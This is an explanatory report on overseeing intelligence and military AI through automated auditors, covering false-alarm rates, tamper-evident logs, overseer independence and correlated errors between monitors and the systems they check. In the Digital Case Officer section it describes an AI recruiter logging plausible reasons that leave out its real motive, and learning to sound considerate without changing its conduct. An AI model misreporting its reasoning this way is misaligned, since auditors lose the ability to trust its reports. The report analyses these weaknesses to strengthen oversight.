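Vieth and Wetzling wanted to base data-sharing alerts on a Dutch practice. The Dutch services write notes that rate foreign partners on five criteria, including their legal powers and data protection. If the agency's systems stored those ratings in machine-readable form, an auditor could automatically flag transfers to high-risk partners. The alert might still come too late for data already sent, since an agency often loses control of what a partner does with it.

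The deletion monitor enforces the simplest rule, because an agency has either deleted data on time or it hasn't. It can also flag early deletions. If a warrant allowed six months of storage, someone may have deleted the data after four because it was no longer useful or because an inspection was due. Sweden's oversight body reportedly already looked for patterns in the amount of material deleted.

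An authorisation tracker would label data with the warrant that allowed its collection and the warrant's purpose and time limit. An overseer could then trace a finished intelligence report back to its warrant, or notice that an agency keeps obtaining warrants it never uses. Software could also compare warrant applications and flag those that are too similar, since members of approval bodies complained to Vieth and Wetzling about justifications that agencies had copied and pasted. In a covert influence campaign, each message could be labelled with the presidential finding that authorised it. An auditor could then list everything the agency had done under that finding and ask whether the President would recognise it.

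Denmark's overseers, who supplied the model for the risk assessment, score each agency system from 0 to 12. A system gets 2 points if it handles a lot of sensitive data, 3 if the overseers don't know whether anything checks its use against the law, 3 if the agency has no internal audit of it, and 2 if the overseers have never inspected it themselves. A system that meets all four conditions scores 10, which counts as high risk. Treating "unknown" as seriously as "no" is sensible because an agency then gains nothing by keeping quiet. But an internal audit that finds no errors adds no points, even if the auditors barely looked. Vieth and Wetzling therefore advise overseers to question the scores and leave time for surprise inspections.

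The talks with telecom companies involve no software. A company's engineers may notice that an agency has connected its equipment to the wrong cable, a mistake that an auditor who sees only the agency's records could easily miss.

Agencies object that their own compliance staff already do much of this work. Vieth and Wetzling accept that duplication could waste an overseer's small budget, but they point out that some internal audits have been poor and that intelligence leaders have ignored others. They want overseers to run at least some tests themselves.

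### What oversight bodies do now

Recent annual reports from Norway and the Netherlands show overseers with extensive access to agency systems, but much less sign of automation.

The EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026) covers Norway's intelligence, surveillance and security services. Parliament elects the committee's seven members. The committee can search the services' systems directly and does not tell them what it searches for. It made 18 inspections in 2025. In describing its methods, the committee mentions briefings, searches, document reviews and interviews, but not software that scans logs automatically.

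The EOS Committee found that Norway's Police Security Service had failed to review about 6,500 registrations within the five-year deadline. The committee suggests that lapses like this could stem from a lack of adequate digital tools. Auditing software is ideal for catching them because it only has to compare two dates to find an overdue entry, and it could list all such entries every morning.

Another violation the committee found would be harder to detect automatically. In November 2025 it told parliament that the Norwegian Intelligence Service had unlawfully stored the content of communications collected in bulk from cross-border cables. The law distinguishes content from metadata, such as the sender and time of a message. The committee said that this distinction had made oversight more difficult, as had the service's purchase of software that did not fit its requirements. An automated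 auditor would probably also have difficulty if the system it was checking did not clearly separate content from metadata.

When the EOS Committee finds a violation, it can criticise the service and urge it to act, but can't give it orders. If someone complains about surveillance and turns out to be right, the committee tells them that the complaint contained valid grounds for criticism. It needs the consent of the service or the ministry to explain what those grounds were.

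The Netherlands divides approval and audit between two bodies. The TIB reviews ministers' permission for intrusive methods and assesses almost 100 requests a week. A separate committee, the CTIVD, checks what the intelligence services do during and after an operation. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the CTIVD has direct access to all relevant information and systems, and the services' staff must answer its questions. Its investigators often search the systems and then ask staff to explain what they found. At least twice a year, they take a sample to check how the services decide whether to disclose unknown software vulnerabilities. The CTIVD has more power over some remedies than its Norwegian counterpart because a temporary law makes its oversight of parts of the services' hacking binding.

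In September 2025 the CTIVD announced an inquiry into how the services use AI and automated data analysis. The committee wants an overview of the uses and their risks to citizens before it decides whether to investigate their legality. People conduct this inquiry. The committee said in its 2018 annual report that it was exploring automated comparisons of the services' data to find deviations, but the investigations it describes for 2025 rely on people who search, sample and interview.

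The committee's latest report on bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people the services have no interest in, suggests that auditors would have plenty to check. *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, summarises the report. The committee found that too many people had access to too much data, and that the services kept data too long and used it for purposes the rules did not allow. It made thirteen recommendations. The services say they will expand their internal logging and are building an application that will limit access to a dataset to the period covered by its permission. The application could prevent some of the violations that auditors would otherwise have to find.

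Vieth and Wetzling describe the access and tools that intelligence overseers in Denmark, Britain and Germany had in 2019, which may have changed since. Danish overseers had direct access to log files and seemed to have more modern audit tools than their German counterparts. British inspectors could search the system in which MI5 staff applied to examine bulk communications data, and could find, for example, every application containing the word "journalist". In Germany, neither the G10 Commission, which authorises surveillance, nor the federal data protection authority had direct access.

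None of these bodies is publicly known to have an AI system that audits an intelligence agency by itself. The closest examples are keyword searches and statistical checks, with people interpreting the results.

### When most alarms are false

An automated auditor would raise false alarms, as the AI strike reviewer did, and the problem gets worse when misconduct is rarer. Suppose an agency's staff make 1,000,000 database queries, of which 1,000 are improper, and an automated auditor flags 95 per cent of the improper queries and 1 per cent of the proper ones.

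| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper queries | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Proper queries | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, about 9 per cent, are correct. The auditor is fairly accurate, but there are 999 proper queries for every improper one, so even a small error rate on proper queries produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

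If each flag takes half an hour to check, the reviewers need 5,470 hours, which is more than a year's work for three people at 1,600 hours each. If the agency makes a million queries every month, the checks require 41 people working full-time. The Danish oversight board had a secretariat of nine in 2019.

False alarms may hurt reviewers' morale as well as take up their time. Someone who has just closed ten false alarms in a row will be inclined to close the eleventh after a glance. Computer security teams face the same problem with intrusion alerts, and Vieth and Wetzling advise overseers to learn from that field's research on "attention fatigue". If the software flagged 95 per cent of the 1,000 improper queries but tired reviewers wrongly dismissed half of those alarms, the whole process would catch only 475. Agency staff would also become less cooperative if most of the questions they had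 to answer were about legitimate work.

Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would cut false alarms to 999, and nearly half of the auditor's flags would be right. But a stricter threshold usually misses more improper queries. If the auditor caught only 60 per cent of them, it would miss 400 instead of 50. An agency might accept that for minor breaches of procedure but not for searches on journalists or political opponents, so it would make sense to set different thresholds for the two kinds of query.

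Grouping related flags would also help. If one analyst's searches for the same number produced forty flags, a single conversation could settle them all. Reviewers could start with the most serious groups and have a colleague recheck a random sample of the flags they dismissed.

Test data can make an auditor look much better than it is. If the same software examined a million test queries, of which one in ten was improper, it would raise 95,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 91 per cent of its flags would be right. An overseer who bought it because of that figure would find that a much smaller share of its flags were right in the agency's real database, where improper queries are rarer.

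The opposite danger is that the software fails to flag improper queries. Shark warns in *AI auditing AI* that managers may rely too heavily on AI that another AI has certified. In the example, the auditor has passed 989,060 queries, 50 of which are improper. Only a random check of unflagged queries would reveal the improper ones, but they make up about 1 in 20,000, so a small sample would almost certainly find none.

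### Logs that reveal tampering

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the log. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even one digit gives a completely different one. The fingerprint of entry number n is

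F(n) = H(entry n, F(n − 1))

H is the calculation, which takes in the text of the entry and the fingerprint of the previous entry.

Suppose entry 500 records the analyst's search for her former husband's number, and she replaces the number with a suspect's. The fingerprint of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. If she corrects entry 501, its fingerprint changes too and no longer matches the one in entry 502. She would have to rewrite every later entry to hide a single change.

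An administrator who controls the whole log could use a program to quickly rewrite it and its fingerprints. The overseer should therefore regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a computer that the agency can't reach. If the administrator then rewrote the log, its fingerprints would no longer match the overseer's copies. If the overseer made a copy every hour, someone would have at most an hour after an entry was logged to alter it unnoticed.

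Even a perfect chain of fingerprints can't reveal an event that nobody logged. In 2025 the CTIVD found that the Dutch civilian intelligence service had passed personal data by word of mouth to the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, and had recorded this only four years later.

An overseer needs a second record to compare with the log to find missing entries. If a database's counter shows 10,412 queries in a day and the log contains 10,380, then 32 are missing. Emil Bock Greve, who headed the Danish oversight board's secretariat, told Vieth and Wetzling that overseers must check the logging tools to make sure the logs are complete and correct. Auditors have to ask people about unrecorded conversations because no counter tracks them.

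Nor do fingerprints make an entry true. If the analyst types a false reason for her search, the log will preserve the lie perfectly.

### The Digital Case Officer

False reasons are a more serious problem when an AI system writes them. *The Digital Case Officer*, published in 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes an AI system to help intelligence agencies recruit spies. The system would search for people with access to secrets, build psychological profiles of them and talk to them online under a false identity. It could manage hundreds of these conversations at once. The proposal's account of such a system at work is a story set in 2028, which a language model wrote.

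Under SCSP's proposal, a human officer would make the final choice of whom to target and decide whether to recruit them. People would also have to approve high-risk tasks for a recruited spy and any other step with significant legal, diplomatic or moral risk. A named officer would answer for everything the system did.

These rules leave a lot to the AI system. In the story, an officer authorises contact with a foreign researcher, and the system exchanges messages with him for a week before she takes over. By the time she decides whether to recruit him, the system has won some of his trust. SCSP itself worries that an AI might exploit a personal tragedy or pretend to be in love with its target. An officer who supervises dozens of conversations is unlikely to read every message in time to stop this, so audits would have to provide much of the protection.

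For that reason, the plan calls for a log of every message, recommendation and action. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, or a specialised internal team would carry out periodic classified audits of the logs, the training data and the algorithms. Each agency would also appoint an AI oversight officer who could make surprise inspections. Inspectors general would receive the numbers of operations, recruitments and compliance problems, though a low number of problems could also result from lax checking. SCSP's sample report describes the problems as "all remediated", which optimistically assumes that every problem will be fixed.

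The plan's most doubtful idea is to have the AI log a short reason for each message, where the target can't see it. SCSP's example is "target showed hesitation about money, so I reassured him about payment". SCSP hopes these notes will help people trust the system's judgement and allow quick audits of its thinking.

An auditor could use the notes to search thousands of conversations for every message that the system recorded as a response to grief or loneliness. The notes might also expose a plainly improper reason that the wording of a message concealed. But the system under audit would be supplying part of the evidence about itself, and a plausible reason may have little to do with how it chose the message. Suppose it has learned that targets reply more often when it mentions their sick children. It might log "target brought up his daughter, so I showed sympathy". The note would be accurate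 but would omit the effect on replies, and an auditor in a hurry would probably accept it.

Training could make this worse. SCSP suggests that officers rate the system's performance and that developers use the ratings to improve it. If officers gave higher ratings when the system's reasons sounded considerate, it could learn to write such reasons without changing how it treated people.

Auditors should therefore treat each note as a claim to test. They could read the conversation with the notes hidden, decide whether the messages were acceptable, and only then compare their view with the system's explanation. They could also change one detail and rerun the conversation on a copy of the system. If the note lists a man's interest in research ethics as the reason for writing to him, but the system stops choosing him once the auditors remove his gambling debts from the file, the note has left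 out the reason that mattered.

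## Independence in law, money and access to information

An auditor who wants to rerun a suspicious conversation on a copy of the system needs someone's permission to make the copy. If the agency that ran the conversation gives that permission, it can also refuse. Institutional independence is freedom from the operating agency's control over appointment, removal, money, mandate and access to information. An overseer can have some of these freedoms and lack others, so it helps to ask about them one at a time:

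1. Who appoints and removes the overseers?
2. Who pays for them?
3. Who sets their mandate?
4. Who controls their access to secret records?
5. Who may publish or report what they find?

### Standards for human overseers

In 2010 Martin Scheinin, then the United Nations special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, compiled a non-binding list of good practices for overseeing intelligence services. It calls for at least one civilian body that is independent of the services and the executive. A public law should set out the body's mandate, and the body should have full access to information, officials and premises, as well as the resources to start its own investigations. Hans Born and Ian Leigh's handbook *Making Intelligence Accountable* (2005), also non-binding, adds that parliament should appoint and, if necessary, remove the members of any body that oversees intelligence on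 its behalf.

The European Court of Human Rights has turned some of the same ideas into law for the 46 members of the Council of Europe. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it doubted the independence of the prosecutors who were supposed to supervise Russian phone tapping, because of how the state appointed them and because they also approved investigators' requests for taps. Russian law barred phone companies from recording interceptions, so the prosecutors had no way to discover a tap that nobody had authorised. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court faulted the United Kingdom for letting a minister authorise bulk interception, a decision it said should belong to a body independent of the executive.

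These rulings concern surveillance and rest mainly on the right to privacy. No comparable line of cases covers covert influence campaigns or air strikes, and the court's rulings do not bind the United States. They are still a reasonable starting point, because an overseer too weak to supervise a phone tap is unlikely to be able to supervise an air strike.

### When removal means changing a setting

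If a government dismisses a human inspector, the inspector can sue or talk to a journalist. An administrator can switch off an automated overseer without either risk, or leave it running but make it ineffective by retraining it, replacing the model or editing its instructions.

Suppose an overseer checks messages drafted for a covert influence campaign and must refer any that name a candidate for office. Someone then narrows the rule to messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. A post that accuses a candidate of taking bribes now passes. The overseer still has the same name and produces a weekly report, and the drop in referrals might look like an improvement in the agency's drafting.

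The law would therefore have to treat any change that affects the overseer's decisions as a kind of removal. It could require the agency to get consent from someone outside it, or to give legislators advance notice with reasons. Security patches can't always wait, so the law would need an emergency exception that requires notice soon afterwards, like the one for urgent presidential findings.

Questions of appointment, money and mandate change a little when the overseer is software. Appointment includes choosing the model and the people who write its instructions, and money includes computing time. If an agency cuts the computing budget by 90 per cent, the overseer may be able to read only one message in ten, even though its rules haven't changed. The mandate determines which operations must be checked, so an agency that can relabel an operation can avoid the check.

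Getting access to information is harder for an automated overseer than for a human one. An inspector who notices a locked room can ask what is in it, but most software reads only the files that someone has given it access to. A person also has to receive the software's alerts, and if they go only to the manager of the operation, that manager can ignore them.

### Three ways to run a checker

The answers to the five questions depend on whether the operating agency, its contractor or an outside body runs the checker.

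| | Operating agency | Contractor | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The agency can change a setting | The agency can end the contract, and the contractor can change the software | Only the body can change the software, but someone can replace its leaders |
| Money | Agency budget | Agency contract | Separate budget from the legislature |
| Mandate | Agency policy | Terms of the contract | Statute |
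| Access | Broad | Whatever the contract and security clearances allow | Whatever the statute grants and the agency actually provides |
| Reporting | Agency leaders | The agency, usually in confidence | The legislature, and the public where secrecy allows |

Suppose the checker refuses one in five drafts in the week before a foreign election. If the agency runs the checker, the head of the operation can ask a technician to loosen the rules, and the drafts may go out that afternoon. This would sometimes be the right decision, because the refusals might be mistaken, but the person making it also has a deadline to meet.

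A contractor might loosen the rules without being told to, because its managers know that the customer is annoyed and when the contract comes up for renewal. They could sincerely describe the change as a reduction in false alarms. The conflict of interest is worse if the same company built the agents that write the drafts, because each refused draft is evidence that its other product is faulty. A contractor can also refuse to support some uses of its technology, but that enforces the company's policies, which may differ from the law.

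An outside body would examine the refused drafts before it changed anything. This review could take days, and some lawful messages would come too late for the election. The body might also lack the background to understand the drafts, since it would depend on the agency for the files.

An oversight body outside the agency would still depend on contractors. Few such bodies could build a capable model themselves, so most would have to buy one, perhaps from a company that sells much more to the agency. They would also need information from the contractor that built the system under review. A right to the agency's files may not provide it, because the agency may never have received the training data or test results. The simplest remedy is to write the overseer's access into the original contract, before the agency has paid for the system and lost its leverage.

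A mixed arrangement seems better than any of the three. The agency would run the checker on its own network, where it could work quickly and have access to the most information. An outside body would control the settings, so the agency could ask for a change but couldn't make it alone. The outside body would also receive a copy of the log and have its own money for tests.

### A watchdog as a model for AI oversight

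The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small US agency that reviews how counterterrorism programmes, including secret ones, affect privacy and civil liberties. Congress made it independent in 2007. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published during the Biden administration, proposes that Congress either expand the board or model a new body on it to oversee all AI in national security systems.

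The board does well on access and fairly well on publication. It can obtain classified documents and question officials, and the law requires it to publish its reports as far as secrecy allows. Its reports on the National Security Agency's collection of phone records disclosed facts that only the agencies had held. But critics, including one of its own members, complained that it did not seek to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet data.

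Money is a greater weakness. The board's 2023 budget was $12.3 million, about 7 cents for every $1,000 of the counterterrorism spending it was supposed to watch, which was an estimated $175 billion in 2018. It had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. Only its chair works full-time. Most members have stayed for about three years of a six-year term, and the board has often had too few members to operate. Just Security recommends full-time members, better pay for technical staff and a committee of outside experts.

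The board's mandate also has gaps, since it covers only counterterrorism and excludes covert operations. The Special Competitive Studies Project nevertheless named the board as a possible auditor for its AI spy recruiter. If the recruiter approached a foreign scientist to learn about a missile programme, the case would probably fall outside the board's remit. Just Security's proposed mandate would cover the recruiter because it includes all AI used in national security systems. But Congress would have to expressly remove the exclusion before such a body could audit covert action. Even then, the body could only recommend that an agency stop using a system.

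The board needs a subpoena to get information held by private companies, and it obtains one through the Attorney General. Under this arrangement, an overseer that wanted a developer's training records would need help from a member of the administration it was overseeing.

### The removals of January 2025

The board proved weakest on the first of the five questions. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House official emailed the Democratic members asking them to resign within two days. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten did not comply and lost their posts, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The administration also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. One member remained, but the law requires three for a quorum.

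LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favor. He held that an unlimited power to dismiss members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On 1 July a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, suspended his order. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated* reports that the court found that only an explicit limit in a statute can protect such officials from removal, and that the law that created the board contains none.

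The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court sided with the President in late June 2026. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* describes a power to dismiss members of "certain" independent boards at will, while Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes his authority over members of independent agencies as unlimited. The difference matters to LeBlanc and Felten, whose case went ahead.

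The lawyer for the privacy board's Democrats argued before the D.C. Circuit in November that Congress had meant the board to be independent. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that Congress had moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted the clause in the original 2004 law that said members served at the President's pleasure. These changes are decent evidence of what Congress intended, but after *Slaughter* the court may decide that Congress's intent makes no difference. No ruling was public by early December 2026.

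Inspectors general, who audit a department from inside and report to both its head and Congress, had a clearer protection. The law required the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing them. Three days after the emails to the board, the White House dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving either. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

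A rule requiring notice of changes to an automated overseer could fail in the same way. The agency would have to tell legislators that it planned to loosen the software's instructions and give them a month to object, but it could go ahead even if they did. The rule would still be worth having, since legislators can't object to a change they don't know about.

American legislators would find it hard to give an automated overseer both the power to block operations and independence from the President. An overseer in the executive branch could have that power, but the President could probably dismiss whoever controls its settings. The President could not dismiss the staff of a congressional body such as the Government Accountability Office. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, and vetoing a strike would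 almost certainly count as exercising it. A congressional body could therefore use an automated system to audit operations, but probably could not make them depend on the system's approval.

The remaining option is oversight by judges, who serve for life. A special court already approves some surveillance, but American courts have usually avoided ruling on whether a particular strike or covert action should go ahead. Congress would also have to give judges a legal standard to apply.

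### Oversight from inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon's office for responsible AI shows how an internal overseer can weaken without being abolished. In 2022 the department put its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in charge of both adopting AI and making it responsible. Officials described the Responsible AI Division's task as speeding up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (full report, 14 October 2026). The two aims often agree, because officers are more willing to use a system that works, but they conflict when a test suggests that a project should stop.

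The office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its head used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 the office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose organisation develops new technology. Each military service or defence agency carries out most of the responsible-AI work on its own projects. By February 2026 the department had 378 uses of AI to track, and most of the division's posts were still vacant.

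The division's working council, where the services and agencies discuss shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The council still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it must meet, so it could stop meeting again without breaking any rule. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026.

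KJZZ reports that officials on six of the ten projects the GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the project in the field, and officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles. The first figure is hard to interpret because a team that finds risks may be doing its job well, and the four projects that did not report risks may be safer or may have had less scrutiny. The GAO also relied on what project officials told it.

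The report is nevertheless a good argument for outside auditors. The GAO works for Congress, and it published shortcomings that the Pentagon had little reason to publicize. But it can't force the Pentagon to follow its recommendations. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staff shortage but had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too little time to draw conclusions from, but the GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations that were still open, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

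Congress required the Pentagon to have a centre for protecting civilians, and that law remained in force while the centre lost most of its staff in 2025. A secure mandate gives an overseer little protection if the operating agency controls its payroll. If a statute guaranteed an automated overseer but left its budget to the agency, the agency could keep the software without keeping anyone who knew how to interpret its alerts.

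### Access to operations in progress

An overseer can do the most good while someone can still stop the operation, but that is when many parliamentary committees have the least access. In the preprint *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared oversight bodies in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and the United States. They asked whether each could lawfully be notified within 72 hours after the state authorised an offensive cyber weapon able to act without human approval of each attack. They concluded that at most the two American congressional intelligence committees could, and only for operations under the covert-action law.

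Laws that give legislators access to secret files often withhold the file on any operation that is still running. Malik and colleagues think this results from a political bargain in which governments agreed to show legislators secret material and legislators agreed not to second-guess operations in progress.

The Australian statute supports Malik and colleagues' reading. Section 29(3) of the Intelligence Services Act 2001 bars the parliamentary committee from reviewing particular operations, whether past, current or proposed. The British law is less strict than they suggest. Section 2(3) of the Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the Intelligence and Security Committee consider an operational matter if the committee and the Prime Minister agree that it is of significant national interest and not part of an ongoing operation. Malik and colleagues rely on that route, but the committee may also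 consider an operational matter when the Prime Minister asks it to, or when it confines itself to information that the agencies or a government department volunteer. British ministers could therefore lawfully notify the committee of an ongoing operation, but the committee can't require them to.

To check their reading of the laws, Malik and colleagues had three instances of a language model classify the same six bodies. All three agreed that only the American committees clearly qualified. Their agreement is weak support, because instances of the same model could easily share a misreading. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise is no substitute for a second human coder.

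The comparison also concentrates on parliamentary committees. Australia has an Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security with strong powers to inspect the agencies' operations, and the Dutch and Norwegian overseers can search the services' systems directly. A fairer conclusion is that legislators generally have no access to ongoing operations unless the executive grants it, while some specialised overseers have better access.

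In the United States, notice of military cyber operations goes to the armed services committees, not the intelligence committees. Malik and colleagues contrast the 48-hour deadline for reporting certain lethal or capture missions with the quarterly briefings on military cyber operations. They overlook section 395 of Title 10, which requires written notice of "sensitive" military cyber operations within 48 hours. This requirement reduces the difference in reporting times, but the notice comes after the operation, and many operations do not meet the definition of "sensitive".

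Malik and colleagues propose a remedy that builds on Canadian law. A Canadian minister can stop a parliamentary committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security, but must give the committee reasons, and the bar ends when the operation does. The proposal would add a duty to notify the committee within 72 hours of authorisation. The notice would cover the targets and likely side effects, and the minister could postpone a full review while the operation ran.

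Malik and colleagues expect that officials would send a bland written summary, so their proposal would let the committee question the people who reviewed the operation in private. Inventing a paragraph is easy, but keeping a false story consistent is much harder when the committee asks which risks the reviewer considered and who approved the result. They admit that nobody has directly tested this idea in secret oversight.

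AI further reduces the effort of writing reports. According to TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has encouraged staff to use the department's chatbot to draft reports that Congress requires, which he said could cut 200 hours of work to five. A report drafted this way can be accurate, but its length and polish no longer show that anyone spent time on the question. If a language model had also done the legal review, the committee would need the right to test the model as well as to question officials.

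### The agencies' case for limits

Agencies have good reasons to restrict access. A leaked strike plan can get soldiers killed, and a leaked file can identify an informant even if it omits his name, for example if only three people attended the meeting he described. Foreign services often share intelligence on the condition that it goes no further without their consent. If they thought every shared report would reach an outside overseer, they might share less.

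A commander who must wait for an outsider's consent can blame the outsider if the operation fails. Overseers who approved an operation may be reluctant to criticise it later, which is one reason to give approval and audit to different bodies, as the Netherlands does.

The need for speed is a good argument against some kinds of approval, but a weak one against notification, because the 72-hour notice would follow the authorisation and the operation could already be under way. The argument would also be weak against an audit that copied the log in the background.

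An automated overseer could send the outside body only a case number and the rule that the operation appeared to break, which would address much of the worry about leaks by legislators or their staff. But agencies keep their most sensitive programmes in separate compartments so that one spy or hacker can't reach them all. An overseer connected to every compartment would undo that protection, because anyone who broke into it could reach all of those programmes.

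The agencies could reduce this risk by running a separate copy of the overseer in each compartment. The outside body would control the settings of all the copies but open a file only when an alert justified it. However, no single copy could detect that two programmes had paid the same informant or that an agency had split one large operation into several small ones, so the outside body would need a few highly cleared people to compare alerts across compartments.

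Even then, an agency would sometimes want to refuse access, and the law could allow this on certain conditions. American law already lets the Secretary of Defense stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an audit that would endanger national security, but the Secretary has to explain the decision to Congress. A similar rule for an automated overseer could require a named official to sign each refusal, give the outside body the reasons and set a date on which the refusal expires. The software could record every file it could not open, so the outside body could compare that list with the refusals it had received.

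## Independence of the model, its data and its updates

Suppose an outside body controls every setting of the software that checks the messages an agency writes for a covert influence campaign. The agency can't loosen the rules or cut the budget, and alerts go straight to the outside body. But the outside body has bought the same language model that the agency uses to write the messages. If the model doesn't recognise a local nickname for a parliamentary candidate, the agency's software could write a post mocking him, and the checking software would approve it for the same reason.

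This overseer has institutional independence but lacks technical independence, which is the separation of its model, data, inputs, computers and updates from those of the system it checks. A statute can require technical independence, but someone still has to test whether the overseer has it.

### Correlated errors

Two systems have correlated errors if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose each of two checkers misses an unlawful request with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r. If r is 0, a miss by one checker makes a miss by the other no more likely. If r is 1, they always miss the same requests. The probability that both miss is

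P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The term p² is how often two unrelated misses would coincide by chance. The rest is the covariance of the misses, which measures how much more often they coincide than chance would produce. If each checker misses 10 per cent of unlawful requests, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Missed by both, per 1,000 unlawful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
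| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

One checker alone would miss 100 of the 1,000 unlawful requests. A second checker would catch 90 of those if its errors were independent of the first checker's, but only 45 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. An agency that tested each checker separately would see the same 10 per cent miss rate in both cases, and could expect ten unlawful requests to get through when the true figure was 55.

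### Models that make the same mistakes

The most obvious component that an operational AI system and its automated overseer could share is the base model, the general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular jobs. An agency could use one copy to plan operations and another to check the plans, but both copies would have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Switching to a different model helps less than one might expect. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark the answers that 39 models gave to difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key and had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the models the questions in multiple-choice form, and used the results to calculate how much more any two models' answers overlapped than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy.

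Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate each model was. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, scoring 51 per cent to the small Qwen model's 41.

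A judge that holds the same false belief as the model under review will mark the wrong answer as right, even if it does not favour that model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share wrong answers. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. The paper also found strongly correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, which is closer to the judgement an overseer has to make.

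Both teams found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers. An agency would naturally want the most accurate models for both its agents and their overseer, but this choice makes the overseer more likely to share the agents' errors.

The formula needs the correlation between two checkers' failures, so agreement on wrong answers can't be used in it directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three recent models from different companies. Each model chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safe answers, the correlation was 0.60.

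If two checkers each missed 10 per cent of unlawful requests and r was 0.56, about 6 per cent of unlawful requests would get past both, six times the 1 per cent expected if the checkers were independent. The statistical uncertainty in r, from 0.42 to 0.68, gives a range of 4.8 to 7.1 per cent.

When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, using the error rates of a separate group of smaller models, the correlation among the leading models on the 400 pairs barely changed. This suggests that the leading models don't fail together only because some questions are hard for every model. The reason for shared failures matters less to an overseer than the failures themselves, since a strike that two checkers wrongly approve is unlawful even if the case was hard.

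### Shared data and inputs

Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same public text, and developers also train models on text that other models wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers mixed different amounts of text from a judge's own model into the training data of other models. The judge's bias towards the resulting models grew with the share of its text in the mixture, and no threshold separated safe amounts from unsafe ones. An agency that trained its agents on reports drafted by the overseer's model could therefore unintentionally bias the overseer towards those agents.

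If an agency's lawyers had wrongly approved a certain type of strike for years, a planner and an overseer trained on the agency's classified files would both treat such strikes as normal. The overseer's training examples should therefore include operations that courts or inspectors later found unlawful, and someone outside the agency should choose the examples.

Even two unrelated models will fail together if they read the same false file. An officer may have understated the casualty estimate, as in the warehouse strike, but honest staff can also produce a false file. Three intelligence reports may all come from one informant who is lying. A drone's camera can't see the families inside a building, no matter how many models examine the video.

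Suppose that for 5 per cent of unlawful requests the file contains nothing that would reveal the problem. Both checkers miss all of these. If each independently misses 10 per cent of the rest, the share that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The total is about 6 per cent, nearly the same as for two leading models with a correlation of 0.56 and accurate files. Better models could reduce the 1 per cent, but the total could not fall below 5 per cent unless the overseer had another source of information.

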